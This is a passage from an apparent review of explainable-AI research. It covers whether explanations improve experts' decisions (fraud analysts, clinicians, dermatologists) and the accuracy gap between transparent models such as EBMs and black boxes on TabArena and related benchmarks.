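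Neither result shows whether people would notice the information, understand it or use it. In the apartment experiments, showing people the coefficients of an eight-feature model made them slightly worse at predicting its prices. A current language model would probably calculate the prices from the coefficients, so an automated test would favour the display that hindered people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions a related problem from earlier work, a "hyper-accuracy distortion" in models that stand in for human participants. Outside research on explanations, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* and found that it did not accurately simulate their behaviour.

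Simulated participants are therefore suited to early research, where they can help researchers find a confusing prompt or narrow forty explanation methods down to three for a human study. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) argues that researchers must demonstrate that simulated participants match human behaviour if they use them to make claims about people. For explanations of classifiers, researchers would need to give people and simulators the same balanced cases, require both to answer, and check whether the explanations that help one group also help the other.

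## Do explanations improve experts' decisions?

People who can predict a model's output do not necessarily make better decisions with its help. Testing whether they do requires an application-grounded evaluation, which measures how experts perform in their real work, such as the share of correct decisions, the time spent per case or the money lost to mistakes.

### Four comparisons

A sound study needs four results on comparable cases: the expert alone, the expert with the model's prediction, the expert with the prediction and an explanation, and the model alone. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows why with an experiment that asked 102 lay people online whether the fat content of a pictured meal exceeded a given percentage. The researchers simulated the AI and set its accuracy at 75%.

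| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 46% |
| Person with the AI's recommendation | 68% |
| Person with recommendation and explanation | 74% |
| AI alone | 75% |

All three comparisons are needed to interpret the result. Comparison with the recommendation-only group shows that 22 of the 28 points gained came from the recommendation rather than the explanations. Comparison with the people who worked alone shows whether the AI helped at all, and the AI's own score shows that participants could have done just as well as their 74% by copying every recommendation.

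Published studies often lack one of these comparisons. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise an experiment in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation than unaided, but no condition showed them the prediction alone, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. Reviews of such studies have the same problem. Of the 34 studies reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 reported better diagnoses with explanations, but most relied on before-and-after comparisons, which may not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's diagnosis.

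In *Explainability in Focus* (edited by Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in their field. One contributor notes that few teams repeat earlier studies. Another counted nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI, which are named inconsistently.

The seminar also sketched a better experiment, in which nurses choose which patient gets an available intensive-care bed. Each nurse chooses alone, then sees an AI's ranking and chooses again. One group sees only the ranking, while the other groups also see an explanation. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers report results separately for right and wrong rankings. This design allows all four comparisons because each nurse's first choice shows how well they do alone.

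### Fraud analysts with LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested explanations with three professional analysts who review payments for an online retailer. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gives each payment a risk score, and the analysts decide the cases in the uncertain middle range. In the first stage of the experiment, the analysts saw only the transaction data. In the second they also saw the score, and in the third they also saw an explanation listing the six most influential features. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models. The researchers selected the payments so that half were fraudulent.

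| Information shown | Payments | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |

Explanations seem to raise accuracy by 5 to 9 points compared with the score alone, but none of these gains was significant. The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, with neither a score nor an explanation. Even the 11-point drop in accuracy after they saw the score was significant only at the lenient 10% level the team used (p = 0.08).

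Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using payments they had not seen. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, which is the actual rate among reviewed cases. Analysts could escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 payments. Two new conditions showed placebo explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the timestamp.

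The researchers also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. They counted a legitimate order as four times its value, because satisfied customers return. Blocking a legitimate order costs 0.8 times its value, and approving a fraudulent one costs three times its value. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. If the analyst approves 8 fraudulent orders and blocks 10 legitimate ones, the loss is $2,400 + $800 = $3,200, or 9.4% of the possible revenue.

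| Information shown | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s |
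| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s |

The score saved 28 seconds per payment, partly because analysts escalated fewer cases, and each escalation counts as 600 extra seconds. It also raised accuracy but did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. Adding explanations slowed the analysts down again and did not significantly improve any measure. The real explanations did no better than the placebos, yet analysts were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with a real explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone.

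Accuracy is misleading with so little fraud, because approving every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any of the seven conditions. The first experiment used a balanced sample, and analysts who are used to seeing little fraud may approve too many orders when half are fraudulent. This could explain why the score appeared to hurt their performance there.

Jesus and colleagues' earlier experiment found no significant gain from explanations over the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues say it did and present their own result as a reversal. The two experiments therefore mostly agree on explanations, and neither can rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Only three analysts took part, they went through the conditions in a fixed order, and each condition in the rerun had only about 75 fraudulent payments. The fall in fraud caught, from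 49% to around 39%, could be chance or real harm.

### Matching papers with reviewers

The fraud study was hard to run because the analysts had to take time away from their regular work. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) explains that some of the same researchers therefore began their next project, on finding reviewers for scientific papers, with a simplified task and lay participants. In the real task, a model scores candidates by how similar their publications are to the submitted paper, and an editor chooses among them.

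*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used news articles in place of papers and reviewers. For each question, the 271 participants read a summary and had three minutes to decide which of three articles it described. They also saw a model's similarity score for each article. In the 12 hard questions, the articles shared a topic and differed only in details, and the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time.

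| Highlights in the articles | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| SHAP: words that raised or lowered the model's score | 35.2% |
| Automatic summary: three key sentences | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to those in the summary | 58.6% |

All three differences from the group without highlights were significant. In a question about a volcano, the deciding detail was that river levels had risen, and SHAP did not visibly highlight it. SHAP shows what influenced the model's score, which is of little use to readers when the score cannot distinguish between the articles. The most successful method pointed readers to the passages they needed to compare, without explaining anything about the model. Readers who used it also answered faster, in 33 seconds instead of 42.

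Most participants in every group with highlights said the highlights were helpful, even in the groups that did worse because of them. People in the SHAP group were the most likely to say there were too many highlights, so showing fewer might have harmed their performance less. It is uncertain how well the results apply to editors, because each summary had exactly one matching article, whereas a paper can have several suitable reviewers.

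### When simplified tasks and stated trust mislead

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether a simplified task predicts what happens in real decisions. They compared two kinds of explanation for the AI's judgement of a meal: photos of four meals it had identified as similar, and a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the study, 102 people made their own decisions, and another 183 did a forward-simulation task, in which they saw the explanation and the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer.

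| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Simulation: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Own decisions: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Own decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A developer who looked only at simulation accuracy would see no difference between the explanations. The decision-makers preferred the ingredient list and said they trusted it more, even though it left people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

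The researchers suggest that simulation forces people to study an explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a follow-up, 11 people thought aloud as they made their decisions, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people in the simulation task had. Talking through each choice may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. The follow-up was tiny, but the team repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

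### What pooled studies show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

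When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, which gives some reason to expect more from experts than from lay participants. However, the type of participant made no significant difference in their data.

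Explanations had no detectable effect either, but this comparison is between experiments that differ in many other ways, so it does not prove that explanations have no effect. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found a possible reason. When participants saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the human and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants also received feedback after each case, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 24 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment had varied feedback at random, so the benefit of feedback remains a hypothesis. Feedback may also be hard to provide at work, where the right answer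 can arrive months later or never.

An explanation can help only if it tells people something useful that they do not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies this idea to two earlier experiments. Explanations improved decisions about fake reviews, which people find hard to detect, but could add little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines an alternative to explaining AI advice, a procedure that collects human and AI judgements independently and uses a human tiebreaker when they disagree. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse on fake reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

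The evidence from medicine is mixed as well. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. This count does not reflect the size of each effect, and only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

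### Over-reliance

People over-rely on an AI when they accept its wrong output or inappropriately leave a decision to it, and under-rely on it when they reject correct output. Researchers cannot tell good reliance from bad by measuring how often people follow advice unless they separate correct advice from incorrect advice.

In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. Two of the three also found that explanations improved performance overall. Explanations can do both because their average effect depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose they raise clinicians' accuracy by 3 points when the AI is right and lower it by 10 points when it is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the net effect is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = +1.7 points. If it is right 70% of the time, the net effect is −0.9 points. The same explanations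 could therefore reduce accuracy at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the study, if the AI is right less often for them.

Other explanations seem to make mistakes easier to catch. In two studies in the same review, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice. In the food experiment, the photos exposed some errors because anyone could see that the "similar" meals were different. Explanations probably reduce over-reliance when they give people something to check, and increase it when they only make the recommendation more convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) fits this view. When shown only the AI's prediction, 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

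*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* contrasts explanations with other remedies that encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's answer.

### Transparent models with experts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns post hoc explanations or simulated AI. Jesus and colleagues had to use post hoc methods because they were not allowed to change the retailer's model. Of the 45 clinical studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, 26 used deep learning, 12 simulated the AI, and only 2 used traditional machine learning, which includes both transparent models and black boxes such as random forests. The review excluded smaller studies and studies of hand-written rules, so it may have missed some relevant trials, but experiments that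 give experts a transparent model are rare.

The nearest example comes from dermatology. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller et al., 2025) builds on a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts features that doctors have names for, then uses them to predict the diagnosis. The system shows dermatologists which known signs of melanoma it found and where. It is only partly transparent, because a neural network still detects those signs in the image.

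Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis and then with the explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Since they always saw the explanations second, on the same images, part of the gain may come from seeing the images again.

Even a cleaner version of this experiment would not isolate the value of a readable rule. To do that, researchers would have to give experts the same transparent model with its rule either visible or hidden, as the apartment-price experiments did with lay people. They would also need to test a black box with post hoc explanations, because a hospital or bank choosing between the two models would have to weigh any benefit of the visible rule against the black box's higher accuracy.

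## How large is the accuracy gap?

The accuracy gap is the difference in held-out performance between the best black box and the best transparent model on the same data. A bank or hospital needs to know its size when deciding whether to give up a readable rule for a black box. Researchers have measured the gap most thoroughly on tabular data, where each case is a row of features such as age, income and number of late payments.

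### Twenty datasets and no strict trade-off

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings for every model, which matters because a black box with poor settings would make the gap look smaller than it is. They tested the models by cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn as the test set. The comparison took 68,500 model runs.

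They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. A strict trade-off would mean that a more transparent model is always less accurate, so a few datasets on which a GAM matches the best black box are enough to refute it. GAMs could still be slightly less accurate on most other datasets. The team judged interpretability by examining the models' plots themselves, without testing readers. According to Billa and colleagues, no other modern GAM in this comparison beat the explainable boosting machine (EBM) or IGANN, a GAM built from neural networks, on both performance and interpretability.

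Most studies that report the size of the accuracy gap find that it is small. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* compared how well GAMs and black boxes predicted deaths and length of stay, using a public database of intensive-care patients. The GAMs' AUC was 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower. In Selbæk and Hammer's study of predictors rebuilt from explanations, a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM reached 0.900.

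### Where transparent models rank on TabArena

Results on a few datasets can favor either side, so a large benchmark with fixed rules is more informative. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. They required, among other things, a real prediction task, between 500 and 250,000 training cases, and data that can sensibly be split at random. They ran each tunable model with its default settings and with 200 random alternatives. Several team members had helped develop competing models. None had developed the EBM, but its developers supplied the range of settings to try for it.

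The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. On each dataset, every model "plays" every other, and the one with the lower error wins. For two classes, the error is 1 − AUC. A model that is rated d points above another should beat it on this share of datasets:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000.

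In the 2025 paper, which combined classification and regression, a tuned EBM ranked 26th of 44 entries and a tuned linear model (logistic regression, for classification) ranked 40th. An EBM had the best result on two of the 51 datasets. The leaderboard has since gained many more black boxes. *TabAbax* (2026) reprints the October 2026 leaderboard with a new model added, for a total of 99 entries. The table shows selected results for the 38 classification datasets. The last column applies the formula to each entry's rating and the tuned EBM's.

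| Entry | Place | Elo | Expected to beat a tuned EBM on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1 | 1,929 | 98% of datasets |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 2 | 1,920 | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 4 | 1,845 | 97% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 25 | 1,416 | 70% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 33 | 1,391 | 67% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 35 | 1,375 | 65% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 47 | 1,340 | 60% |
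| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 53 | 1,302 | 55% |
| EBM, tuned | 59 | 1,268 | – |
| EBM, default settings | 63 | 1,245 | 47% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 84 | 1,070 | 24% |
| Linear model, tuned | 88 | 1,027 | 20% |

LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are widely used packages for boosted trees. Tuned LightGBM is 107 points ahead of the tuned EBM, which gives LightGBM an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−107/400)) ≈ 0.65, so the EBM should win on about a third of the datasets. Without tuning, the EBM rates higher than XGBoost (1,225) and LightGBM (1,185), though well below CatBoost (1,377). A team without time for tuning may lose no accuracy by choosing the transparent model.

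The models at the top are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. To classify new cases, such a network takes in those cases and the user's training table and outputs predictions without further training. The TabAbax classifier, 12th on the list, computes its predictions from about 29 million weights and the training table, so nobody could follow how it reaches them.

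These models have widened the gap. In the 2025 paper, the highest-rated entry was expected to beat a tuned EBM on 87% of the 51 datasets. By October 2026, the figure had risen to 99% because the EBM's best competitors had improved. Boosted trees have also fallen behind, so an organisation that still uses LightGBM already gives up most of the accuracy it would lose by using an EBM.

None of the 99 entries is a single decision tree or a rule list, which are the easiest models for a person to simulate. The leaderboard therefore cannot show how much less accurate those models would be.

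### What a win is worth

Elo ratings are based on wins, regardless of their size. A model that loses on every dataset by an AUC of 0.001 gets the same rating as one that loses on every dataset by 0.1. Erickson and colleagues also published results for each dataset, which show the size of the differences. The table below illustrates them on nine of the two-class datasets, but it does not summarize the benchmark. Its last column is the best result from any model in 2025, including ensembles.

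| AUC on held-out data | Linear, tuned | EBM, tuned | LightGBM, tuned | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a marketing campaign | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.911 | 0.919 |
| Android malware | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| Bank telemarketing | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Blood donation | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Customers leaving | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.932 |
| Insurance purchase | 0.735 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.773 |
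| Credit risk | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Airline satisfaction | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

LightGBM beats the EBM on seven of the nine datasets, but the median difference is 0.002. For credit-card default, this means LightGBM correctly ranks about two more of every 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. The largest difference is 0.010. Compared with the best result from any model, the EBM's median shortfall is 0.010. That figure is somewhat too high, because the highest of dozens of scores on the same test data is partly due to luck.

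Some of these differences are also smaller than the noise. For blood donation, scores varied by about 0.03 from one split of the data to another, which is more than the difference between any two models' scores in that row. For airline satisfaction, scores varied by only about 0.001, so the EBM's shortfall of 0.009 there is real.

Linear models are less consistent. A tuned linear model beats the EBM on two datasets and comes within 0.005 AUC on two more, but its AUC is 0.108 lower on the dataset for predicting which customers will leave a company. It trails LightGBM by a median of 0.017. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claims that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. This is nearly true of EBMs and boosted trees, but not of linear models, whose loss in AUC ranges from zero to about 0.1.

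TabArena's other main measure, improvability, can give a more alarming impression. It is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's error:

(error − best error) / error × 100%

For bank telemarketing, the EBM's error is 0.237 and the lowest is 0.234, so its improvability is about 1%. For airline satisfaction, the errors are 0.014 and 0.004, which gives about 71%, although the AUC differs by only 0.010. Over the nine datasets, the EBM's improvability averages 15%, but the median is 7%, because one nearly solved task pulls up the average. A fall in error from 0.014 to 0.004 would matter more in a system that screens millions of cases than in a customer survey.

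On the October 2026 leaderboard, average improvability for classification was 22.7% for the tuned EBM, 20.0% for tuned LightGBM and 33.1% for the tuned linear model. The gap between the EBM and LightGBM is again much smaller than the gap between either of them and the best model.

### Regression shows a wider gap

A study that averages over classification and regression will overstate how much accuracy EBMs lose as classifiers. On the 13 regression datasets, tuned LightGBM is 347 Elo points ahead of the tuned EBM and should beat it on 88% of datasets, compared with 65% for classification. LightGBM should beat a tuned linear model almost every time.

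The differences in error are also larger. Regression error is usually measured by the root mean squared error, which is a typical distance between prediction and truth that gives extra weight to large mistakes. The EBM's error was 5% higher than LightGBM's when predicting the strength of concrete, 17% higher for diamond prices and 32% higher for the noise of an aircraft wing section. For wing noise, the linear model's error was more than three times LightGBM's.

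Part of the reason may be that small errors matter less in classification. If a defaulter's estimated risk is 0.7 when it should be 0.8, the ranking often stays the same and so does the AUC. In regression, every such deviation adds to the measured error.

### Single and ensembled EBMs

The leaderboard separately lists ensembled EBMs, which take a weighted average of the predictions of EBMs trained with different settings. In the 2025 paper, the ensemble took 0.20 seconds to make predictions for a thousand cases, while the tuned EBM took 0.02, which suggests that the ensemble typically combined around ten EBMs.

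The average of several GAMs is another GAM if the software averages their scores. If one model's curve for late payments is f and the other's is g, the average model has the curve (f + g)/2, which is just as easy to read. If the software averages probabilities instead, no single set of curves produces exactly the same results. For example, suppose two EBMs give an applicant scores of 0 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98. The average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to a score of about 1.05, while averaging the scores would give 2. The models being averaged may also use different pairs of features, so a reader would have many more surfaces to look at.

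The ensemble gains little in return. Its classification rating is 34 points higher than the single tuned EBM's, so it should beat that model on 55% of datasets. On the nine datasets above, it raised the AUC by at most 0.005, and on five of them it didn't raise it at all. Anyone who chooses an EBM because it can be read has little reason to use the ensemble.

Even TabArena's "single" entries by default combine eight copies of each model, trained on overlapping parts of the data. Copies with the same settings should have similar curves, so a single EBM would probably perform almost as well, but the published figures may slightly overstate its performance. They may also do so because the software failed to stop the EBM's training at the one-hour limit that applied to other models, though Erickson and colleagues say that this affected only a small fraction of runs.

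### Data that cannot be split at random

TabArena assigns cases to training and test sets at random, but a lender has to train on past applicants and predict for future ones, and a hospital may use a model on patients from a ward that provided no training data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a companion benchmark, BeyondArena, to cover such situations. It has 142 datasets, some split by time and others by group, so that one person's records, for example, are all in the training set or all in the test set.

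The study found that openly available foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but that tuned traditional methods beat them on larger or grouped data. According to TabAbax, newer foundation models have since taken the top overall places on BeyondArena.

The linear model does somewhat better on BeyondArena than on TabArena. Based on the classification ratings in *TabAbax*, tuned LightGBM should beat a tuned linear model on 75% of BeyondArena's datasets, compared with 88% of TabArena's. The benchmarks have different datasets and competitors, so the change could have several causes. It is consistent with the idea that complex models lose some of their advantage when new cases differ from the training data. BeyondArena's 41 entries do not include an EBM, so it is unclear whether the strongest transparent models also do better there.

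### Choosing among transparent classifiers

The gap also depends on finding the best transparent model for the data, which Billa and colleagues' benchmark shows is harder for classification than for regression. They tested nine transparent methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 two-class datasets. They used four methods (EBMs, IGANNs, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours) for both tasks, so their total of sixteen counts these twice. The other three classifiers were logistic regression; naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent; and GOSDT, which searches for a provably optimal small tree.

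EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually performed best on regression tasks, and the researchers could predict from a dataset's properties which method would do well. For classification, they found no stable ranking. The methods' results overlapped heavily, and properties such as the number of features or class imbalance did not reliably indicate which method to choose.

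This benchmark compares transparent models only with one another, so it does not measure the accuracy gap. It does show that studies using one method to represent all transparent classifiers will tend to overstate the gap. Among the nine TabArena datasets, logistic regression was the better transparent model for blood donation and the marketing campaign, even though EBMs rate far higher overall. A developer should therefore try several transparent classifiers and compare them by cross-validation.

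Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly search for small models took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The extra time is needed only once, during training, and the resulting model may be very quick to use.

### Image classifiers with concepts

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) isn't useful for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Researchers instead put a step that people can interpret inside a neural network. The rest of the network, called the backbone, stays opaque and turns pixels into more abstract features.

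A concept bottleneck model makes the network pass all its information through concepts that people have named. For a classifier of bird species, the procedure is:

1. People label the training photos with concepts, such as "red crown" or "striped wing", as well as with the species.
2. A neural network learns to estimate from the pixels how likely each concept is to be present.
3. A small model, often a linear one, learns to predict the species from the concept estimates alone.

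Suppose the last step gives "red crown" a weight of 3 and "striped wing" a weight of −2 for a certain woodpecker. If the network estimates 0.9 and 0.2 for these concepts, the woodpecker's score is 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.3. In this network, unlike an ordinary one, a birdwatcher who sees that the wing is clearly striped can change the second estimate to 1, which lowers the score to 0.7.

Developers can train the two parts one after the other or together. Joint training favours accuracy because the network can adjust its concept estimates to improve the final prediction. But the estimates may then carry information about the species that is unrelated to the concepts they are named after. A jointly trained model may therefore have a smaller accuracy gap partly because it is less transparent than it looks.

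### Image classifiers with prototypes

Prototype-based classifiers need no concept labels. They compare parts of a new photo with stored examples from the training photos, as ProtoPNet did in the HIVE experiments. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The backbone divides the photo into a grid and describes each patch by a list of numbers.
2. For each prototype, the software finds the patch whose description is closest and computes the squared distance, d².
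3. It converts the distance into a similarity. One common formula is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds the results for each class, and chooses the class with the highest total.

A close match with d² = 0.1 has a similarity of about 2.4, and a poor match with d² = 4 has a similarity of about 0.2. A user can see which patch matched which prototype and how much each match added to the total, but not why the backbone produced similar features for two patches.

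### Is there a gap for images?

A fair test compares a concept or prototype model with an unconstrained network on the same backbone. Researchers replace the concepts or prototypes with an ordinary final layer and train both versions on the same photos. If the backbones differed, a prototype model with a new backbone could beat an ordinary network with an old one, and the accuracy gap would seem to have disappeared.

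*Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that there need not be a gap. It says many computer vision techniques make deep networks much more interpretable without reducing their accuracy, even on the most challenging benchmarks. Its examples include a prototype network by Chen and colleagues (2019) and the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues (2020).

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for tabular data. Most of the cited papers introduced the methods they tested, and Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons made to present a new model can unintentionally favour it. A developer may, for instance, spend much more time improving the new model than the baseline. TabArena reduces this problem by testing the same number of settings for every tunable model. A model that matches an unconstrained network on one backbone may also still be less accurate than the best black box available,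 which may use a much larger backbone or more training data.

Prototype networks are transparent only in their final step, and people in the HIVE experiments often accepted their wrong predictions. Even a prototype network that matched a black box's accuracy would therefore not show that a readable model can do so. Readers can follow an EBM's entire calculation, so an EBM's gap of 0.002 and a prototype network's gap of zero measure the accuracy lost for different amounts of transparency.

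### Text and sparse networks

Text falls between the two cases. Words have meanings of their own, so a logistic regression with one weight per word, like the hotel-review classifier that Arora and colleagues used, is fully transparent. But it ignores word order, so it gives the same score to "not good, but cheap" and "good, but not cheap". A concept bottleneck model can handle such sentences, because a language model first scores concepts such as "praises the price" and a linear model then adds up the scores, but only this last step is readable, as with birds. For open-ended tasks such as writing or answering questions, nobody can measure the gap, because there is no transparent language model to compare with the black boxes.

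Another approach tries to make a language model's internal calculations readable. In an ordinary network, each unit is connected to thousands of others, which is too many for anyone to trace a calculation by hand. Developers can leave each unit with only a few connections by forcing most of the weights to stay at zero during training. Researchers can then look for a circuit, a small group of units and connections that carries out one task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. But a network with few connections can represent less than a full one of the same size, so it has to be much larger to perform equally well. The missing connections save little computing time, because AI chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers. The model as a whole is also still far from transparent, because a circuit explains only one small task and the rest of the network is too large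 to follow.

### The gap by type of data and model

The table collects the estimates. The figures for tabular data compare tuned, non-ensembled models with tuned LightGBM unless the table lists another black box. The win rates come from the October 2026 ratings, and the differences in AUC and error come from the datasets that Erickson and colleagues reported on in 2025.

| Data and transparent model | Typical loss | Black box expected to win on |
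|---|---|---|
| Tabular classification, EBM | Median AUC loss of 0.002 on nine datasets (from a gain of 0.004 to a loss of 0.010) | 65% of datasets |
| Tabular classification, EBM against LimiX-2 | Not reported as AUC; the best model on each dataset has an error that is on average 23% lower than the EBM's | 98% |
| Tabular classification, linear model | Median AUC loss of 0.017 on nine datasets (from a gain of 0.004 to a loss of 0.104) | 88% |
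| Intensive-care predictions, GAMs against black boxes | AUC loss of 0.002 to 0.009 | – |
| Tabular regression, EBM | Error 2% to 32% higher on five datasets | 88% |
| Tabular regression, linear model | Error from 7% higher to more than three times as high on four datasets | Over 99% |
| Images, concept or prototype models against ordinary networks | None, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, but only the last step is transparent | – |
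| Open-ended text | No transparent model exists for comparison | – |

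## Why do transparent models lose accuracy?

A classifier can fall short of the best possible accuracy because no model of its type fits the problem well, because there is too little training data to identify the best one, or because the algorithm fails to find it. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the third cause to an older analysis that covered only the first two. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still divides the error of neural networks this way.

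Let R(h) be the error rate of a model h on new cases, and R* the lowest error rate that any rule could reach with the same features. R* is rarely zero, since two applicants with identical records may behave differently. For a model ĥ that an algorithm picks from some class, such as all trees with up to eight leaves,

R(ĥ) − R* = [R(h_best) − R*] + [R(h_train) − R(h_best)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h_train)]

Here h_best is the model in the class that does best on new cases, and h_train is the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error.

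*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats requiring interpretability as restricting a developer to a subset of the models they would otherwise consider. The best model in the subset also belongs to the larger class, so the restriction cannot lower the approximation error. It usually lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. With n training cases, the estimation error is at most on the order of √(d/n), where d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way.

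Whether the accuracy gap appears therefore depends on the amount of data. If both algorithms find h_train and the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, then 100 times more data divides that error by ten.

| Excess error in percentage points | Transparent model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 4 | 1 |
| Estimation error with 500 cases | 2 | 6 |
| Total with 500 cases | 6 | 7 |
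| Estimation error with 50,000 cases | 0.2 | 0.6 |
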